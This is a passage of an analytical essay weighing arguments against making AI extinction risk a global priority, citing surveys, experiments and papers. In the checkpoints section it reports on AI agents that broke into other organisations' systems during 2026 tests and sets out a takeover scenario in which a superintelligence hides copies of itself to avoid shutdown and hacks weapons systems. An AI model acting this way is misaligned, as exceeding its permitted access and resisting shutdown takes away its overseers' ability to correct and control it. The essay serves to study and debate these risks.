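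The study asked experts who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it, questions that the Lancet figures and the tournament's medians don't cover. The experts thought that users of AI and the general public were the most vulnerable, while the companies that build general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the most responsibility. The people best placed to reduce a risk may therefore suffer little of the harm if they fail. The same is true of nuclear war. The commission estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would suffer nearly a third of the health loss, mostly through famine, although no country there has nuclear weapons.

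Donors need to know who bears a risk as well as how bad it is. A severe risk may need little outside help if the people causing it would also be harmed, since they already have a strong reason to prevent it. But a smaller risk that falls on strangers may go unattended for decades.

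## Three arguments against giving AI extinction risk priority

Some people who worry about the harm AI already does to people think that talk of human extinction is one reason the harm continues. Many of them objected publicly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

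"Alongside" is much weaker than "first". Somebody could sign the statement while ranking AI below both pandemics and nuclear war, or while thinking that AI safety already has enough money. The press release went further, but only far enough to make AI equal to nuclear war. Its headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, asked for the same level of effort that countries had put into reducing nuclear risks.

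The statement is therefore harder to refute than the ranking. If extinction from AI isn't one of the world's top problems, it can't be the top one, so refuting the statement also refutes the ranking. But a critic who showed that pandemics deserve more money than AI would refute only the ranking.

### Who agrees with the statement

In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the centre's sentence, and 70 per cent agreed with it. In 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares these figures with the views of people who came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed a survey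 both before and after the event.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |

The rise from 93 to 96 per cent is a net change of two people. The median estimate jumped by 20 points because people chose from wide bands, but only 35 of the 89 changed their answer. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey was 5 per cent, although the Harvard respondents had to assume that nobody would seriously restrain AI companies.

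Newcomers were the easiest to persuade. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. If an hour's discussion can move newcomers that much, widespread public agreement is weak evidence that the statement is right.

Agreement with the statement also doesn't mean people worry about AI most. In another poll, YouGov found that 46 per cent of American adult citizens were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but AI ranked only fifth among the poll's nine possible causes of extinction.

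### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three objections that critics had made in interviews and opinion pieces and wrote them out as premises and conclusions. They don't claim that any one critic accepts every premise. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral judge. The first argument is:

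1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

So talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

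The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that work on extinction risk takes attention away from other problems, which is true of work on any problem. To show that extinction risk shouldn't be a priority, critics also need the premise that the loss outweighs the gain.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They suspect that most signatories think runaway AI is still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody can predict. They argue that existing systems, by contrast, are already doing harm and are sure to make inequality worse. They also argue that if the executives who signed believed that current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut their data centres at once. Finally, they are wary because the regulations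 these executives propose would strengthen their own companies.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to giving extinction from AI the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three of the four work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the fourth works at Google. They emphasise that resources are limited, since governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every danger. Some rules might also work against each other. A ban on releasing AI models openly could help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues would still fund some research on extinction, particularly if it also had immediate uses, such as detecting when AI systems manipulate people.

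Swoboda and colleagues think the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Its weakest part is the first premise, that talk of extinction is responsible for four trends. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could easily explain both the investment and the alarm. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

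The Newsom example shows that a politician can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how many more bills on privacy or discrimination California might have passed if legislators and campaigners had spent less time on the bill he vetoed.

### What experiments show about distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely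 those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
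|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 is what one would expect if talk of extinction distracted people, and it only just missed the usual threshold for significance. But it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

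Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

We can learn little about budgets and laws from the experiments. Participants could give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a government has to divide limited money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Richards and colleagues were worried about exactly these things, so their version of the argument remains largely untested. Researchers could test it by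 tracking what legislatures and funders did as talk of extinction increased, though it would be hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

Even clear evidence of distraction within AI policy wouldn't show how a donor should rank AI against other global problems. If a foundation moves money from malaria nets to AI safety, children at risk of malaria lose out, not people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

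### Does urgency matter more than size?

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies to a *Nature* editorial against talking about an AI doomsday. His reply doesn't depend on whether such talk is a distraction. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People can also work on present and future risks together, since the same regulators will have to deal with both. He suggests using commercial aviation as a standard. It has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and he thinks an acceptable risk of extinction from AI could be no higher than that.

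The principle is a good reason not to dismiss a risk, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. At $5,000 a life, roughly what GiveWell's charities spend, removing that risk entirely would be worth about $4 million. So a risk can be far above Price's threshold for taking it seriously but still far too small to be the top priority.

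People in AI often use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI ends civilisation. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (September 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that "p(crisis)" should worry us more. He means the near-certainty that AI will soon contribute to dangerous events such as cyberattacks, market disruption and attacks with biological weapons, to some of which it already contributes on a small scale.

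A nearly certain crisis could still deserve lower priority than extinction risk, because it might be much smaller. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would cause 800 times as many expected deaths as a crisis certain to kill 100,000 people. Near-term work could still do more good per dollar if it were cheap and reliable, but Bremmer's case would then depend on tractability. His list of crises also overlaps with the dangers he wants people to worry about less, since a biological weapon made with AI's help could in principle cause extinction.

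### Fixing human failings instead

The next argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine starts from the idea that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, short-sighted or malicious:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by correcting those failings.
3. So people can reduce the risk by correcting those failings.
4. There are good reasons to correct them anyway.
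5. If the last two claims are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

So there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

The conclusion follows, but the fifth claim is weak. Driver error contributes to most car crashes, and there are many reasons to want better drivers, but carmakers still fit airbags. If better regulation and more careful developers halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the remaining 5 per cent could still justify a lot of work. Researchers may also have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

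A different problem with the first premise is that several research groups might each act sensibly and publish results that become dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, and so a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone choose what to fix. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can reduce many AI risks by dealing with ordinary carelessness and malice, but they don't think this justifies neglecting takeover scenarios. They also doubt that people can correct their failings well enough, since experts as eminent as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

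Lazar and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument, saying that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help will be able to do much earlier. This is plausible for a cyberattack or an engineered virus, and it supports working on misuse first. Some of that work, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would also make things harder for a rogue AI. Other safeguards wouldn't. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, does nothing about a system that causes harm without being asked. 80,000 Hours already ranks AI-enabled power grabs almost level with loss of control, so it could accept much of their argument and still put AI first.

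### Chances to step in

Critics who accept that superintelligent AI could be dangerous often expect people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice for dealing with a malevolent, all-powerful computer was simply not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument like this:

1. AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build superintelligent AI, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off if it becomes threatening.
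3. At every checkpoint, people can intervene to prevent or reduce the danger.

So people can prevent AI from becoming an existential threat by making the right decisions.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a chance to "prevent or reduce" a danger may only be a chance to reduce it. Changing the third premise to "prevent" would fix this, but that premise is already the weakest. Even then, the argument would show only that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, while a donor needs to know how likely they are to step in and succeed. The classic argument about superintelligence, by contrast, showed only that a catastrophe could happen.

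Richards and colleagues give the most detailed reasons for optimism. AI systems can't mine metal, build power stations or make chips without people, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. As the economy moved towards full automation, people would see that extinction was becoming a realistic threat and could give it higher priority then.

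Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get around all the later checkpoints by making money on financial markets, persuading people to help it, hacking into weapons systems and hiding copies of itself in case somebody tried to switch it off. This reply partly depends on how they define superintelligence. If a system is by definition better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, hardly any safeguard will look adequate. The checkpoints are more useful against the weaker systems that would probably come first, and stopping those might prevent anyone from building the stronger ones.

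An AI that needed people might also treat them badly. Farmers depend on cattle, but the cattle have no say in how the farm runs. Richards and colleagues discuss only extinction, so even if they are right, AI could leave people alive but permanently powerless.

The decision whether to build superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint, because people would still be in control. But they would have to recognise the danger beforehand and agree to stop. New abilities sometimes surprise AI developers, and none of the leading companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. The partial pauses of 2026 were more encouraging, though the companies paused only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bremmer thinks governments are unlikely to do better, because the United States is racing China, and China doesn't want rules that would limit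 its own development.

Price describes a case in which people had a clear chance to step in. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA officials objected. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. The engineers had understood the problem for months, and delaying the launch would have cost far less than giving up a profitable technology.

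Arvind Narayanan, who had also criticised the 2023 statement, and Sayash Kapoor think people will have more time than that. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", disputes several claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without aligning it. If AI takes decades to spread through hospitals, banks and armies, people will have many chances to find faults before they depend on it. But slow adoption offers less protection against accidents inside AI companies. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests, before any hospital or bank had to rely on them.

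According to the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also want to give low priority to "speculative" risks as a category. That would be a mistake if it meant treating every risk that nobody can measure as small.

If the checkpoints are real, somebody has to test new systems for dangerous abilities, decide which results should stop a project, and persuade competitors to stop as well. AI safety donors already pay for much of this work. The checkpoints argument is therefore a better reason for optimism than for refusing to fund the work.

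### Where the two sides disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the reasons that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views of AI between 2018 and March 2026. Three language models split each guest's argument into premises and sorted these by type. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

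For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. In the table, "facts" means claims about the present or the past, and the figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
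| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over how AI works or what it will do. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and people wouldn't get a second chance. By contrast, about a third of the disagreements in the podcast's discussions of AI companions were over values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person.

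The results come from a single podcast that often features scientists and engineers. Speakers left about two-fifths of the value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some disagreements over values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this check did not cover how the models had classified the disagreements.

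People who argue about whether AI will kill everyone aren't necessarily arguing about whether preventing it should be a priority. The question of priority depends more on definitions and values. Lazar and colleagues require a global priority to be urgent, while the Center for AI Safety's use of the term includes preparation for systems that don't exist yet. Evidence about how quickly AI improves could bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer together, but it might not reconcile two people who agree that the danger is twenty years away and disagree about whether to deal with today's injustices first.
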